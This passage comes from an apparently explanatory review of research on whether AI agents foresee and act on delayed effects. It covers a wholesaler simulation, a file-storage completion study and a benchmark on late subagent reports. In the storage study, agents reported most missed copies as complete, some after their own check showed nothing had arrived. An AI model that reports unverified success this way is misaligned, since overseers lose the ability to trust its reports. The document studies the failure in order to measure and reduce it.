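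The Saturday clean-up could serve as a direct test. Researchers could give an agent the misdated events and permission to read the job schedule, without mentioning the schedule in the task. They could record whether the agent reads it before making the update, whether it predicts the deletion, and whether it changes its plan. They would then move the simulated clock to Sunday and count the remaining events, because a benchmark without this step would score the update as a success.

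### Acting on what the agent knows

The best evidence on how models act on delayed effects comes from SMB Bench, a simulation in which a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, who work at Oro AI, a company that develops agents, built it and describe it in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026). Each morning starts a new conversation, so the model's only information about earlier days is in its own notes and the business's records.

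Several harmful effects are delayed. If the wholesaler delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce the restaurant's orders by about two-thirds. The model can prevent this by turning on "cover", which fills any gap with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Overusing cover leaves too little cash for ordinary stock.

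Sixteen models completed 859 runs. Only three of them earned more on average than a fixed rule that ordered according to recent sales. The rule earned $6,412 per run, GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model at $7,749, and a scripted expert earned $10,795.

In a study of nine models, customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 runs. The models wrote down the link between short deliveries and falling orders in 69 of these runs (21%). In only 12 runs (4% of the 323) did they also protect all six business customers within three days of writing it down. Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 runs but did not protect all six customers in time in any of them.

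The 4% figure understates the models' performance. GPT-6 Astra had already covered 93.5% of its customers' products by day 14, so it had little decline to explain. A fairer measure is the share of runs with a written link that had a timely response, which is still low at 17% (12 of 69).

Models also often failed to act on their own forecasts. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down expected demand for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage, yet broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed similar episodes for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol with the orders the models' notes had called for, the business did better.

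Training improved the model's actions more than its understanding of delayed effects. The researchers restored the business to a recorded morning late in the quarter, let Qwen3.8-27B continue from there several times, and rewarded the continuations that made more profit than the original run. On a business it had not seen, the trained model recognised the effects of stock shortages about as often as the untrained one (86% against 85%), but it reversed its customer protection 1.0 times per run, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model. Its average loss fell by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so it is uncertain whether training improved profit.

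The structure is similar to that of long-running software maintenance, where an agent starts each session afresh, relies on notes, and sees a consumer's complaint weeks after the change that caused it. In that setting, a correct diagnosis in an agent's notes is poor evidence that the agent will act on it.

The simulation provides much less evidence about foresight before a single irreversible action. A buyer who disappoints a restaurant can watch its orders fall for weeks and then change course, but an engineer who deletes a table may be unable to correct the mistake. The normal and changed businesses looked identical on the first morning, so no read-only check could have revealed how customers would react, whereas a software agent can often predict a delayed effect by reading a schedule or an expiry date. The researchers also studied only one kind of business and chose delayed effects that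 were costly enough to measure, so the failure rates don't apply directly to software.

### Knowing when an action is complete

Agents can also misjudge effects that should appear within seconds. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested seven models on a live storage service whose sites update at different times. In the main task, the agent had to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked the destination site every three seconds for 30 seconds.

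In 56 ordinary trials, 23 copies missed the deadline, and the agents reported 21 of these as complete. They had checked something first in 20 of the 21 cases. In six cases, the check showed nothing at the destination, but the agent reported success anyway. In five, the agent assumed the copy had arrived because the transfer was submitted successfully. In four, it read the parent folder's size and mistook it for the file's.

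Delay did not cause most of these failures. In 19 of the 23 missed copies, the agent had requested no transfer or named the wrong target, so waiting longer wouldn't have helped. The ordinary instructions also didn't state the deadline. When the researchers supplied the deadline and the exact target, missed copies fell from 23 to 8, but the agents still reported 6 of those 8 as complete.

The study compared four ways of deciding whether a task was complete. The second task, deletion, required the file to disappear from every site.

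| Basis for the decision | Missed copies accepted (of 23) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| No errors from calls or service health | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| Another model reading the agent's transcript | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One independent check when the agent reports | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The researchers then had the separate program accept a task as complete only after observing the required state. Otherwise, the program waited or sent the agent back to try again. Of 112 copying trials, half of them with an artificial 35-second delay, it confirmed 109 and ended three as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109, so the confirmed state lasted. However, the program compared only file sizes and would have accepted a corrupted file of the right size.

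Late results from other agents also cause trouble. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 200 tasks in which a main agent gives parts of the work to subagents and keeps working while they report back. In one task, the main agent saves an agreement to buy goods for $42 and should keep it when an older offer arrives. In another, a subagent reports that its tests have passed, but a second subagent has since changed the code, so the main agent should run the tests again.

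Half of each score measures how the agent responds to the late report, and half measures the outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest at 45.1 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest at 19.2. For three of the agents, the researchers also ran a prepared response to each event. These responses scored at least 96, so the tasks are solvable. The agents averaged 40.2 on outdated reports and only 8.6 on duplicate ones, which often need no action. These averages include zeros for runs that ended before the report arrived, so they combine two different errors, ending too early and misreading a report.

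Agents completed 26.0% of tasks when reports arrived one at a time and 29.7% when all reports arrived together. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their whole plan after each report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Waiting for every report before acting may therefore be the simpler remedy where the schedule allows it.

### Better models, better tools or an independent observer

Better models may fix only some of these failures. Current models differ widely in prediction, with a 22-point spread in *MongoBench*. In Li's LIMBO tests, frontier models handled lost replies far better than weaker ones, but they still duplicated more than half of the writes that were still in transit, which no check could reveal. A better model also has to check, and the larger GPT models in the study by Qian and colleagues did so less often than the smaller ones.

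A second position is that the guarantee must come from tools. Running the query brought three of the four models in *MongoBench* to at least 99.7%, and idempotency keys prevented nearly all duplicates in Li's tests. This is the strongest evidence for preventing harm, because these tools work before or during the action. But their protection is narrow. The query tool shows which rows a deletion would remove, but not whether a job needs them that night. The model can also pass the tool the wrong input, so Chen, Qiu and colleagues recommend running the original filter and returning the database's answer unchanged.

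The third position is that an independent observer must confirm the result. The 109 uncontradicted completions support this position, and the observer added only 5% to 17% to the model charges of the two agents whose costs the study measured. This evidence is stronger than any for trusting an agent's own report that it has finished. But the observer confirms the result after the action, which is too late if the action has destroyed the only copy of something.

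An observer also needs to know what to watch and for how long. Thirty seconds was enough for most of the file copies, but a quarterly job may not fail until three months after the change. Anyone who told the observer to check that job's output in October would already have foreseen the effect.
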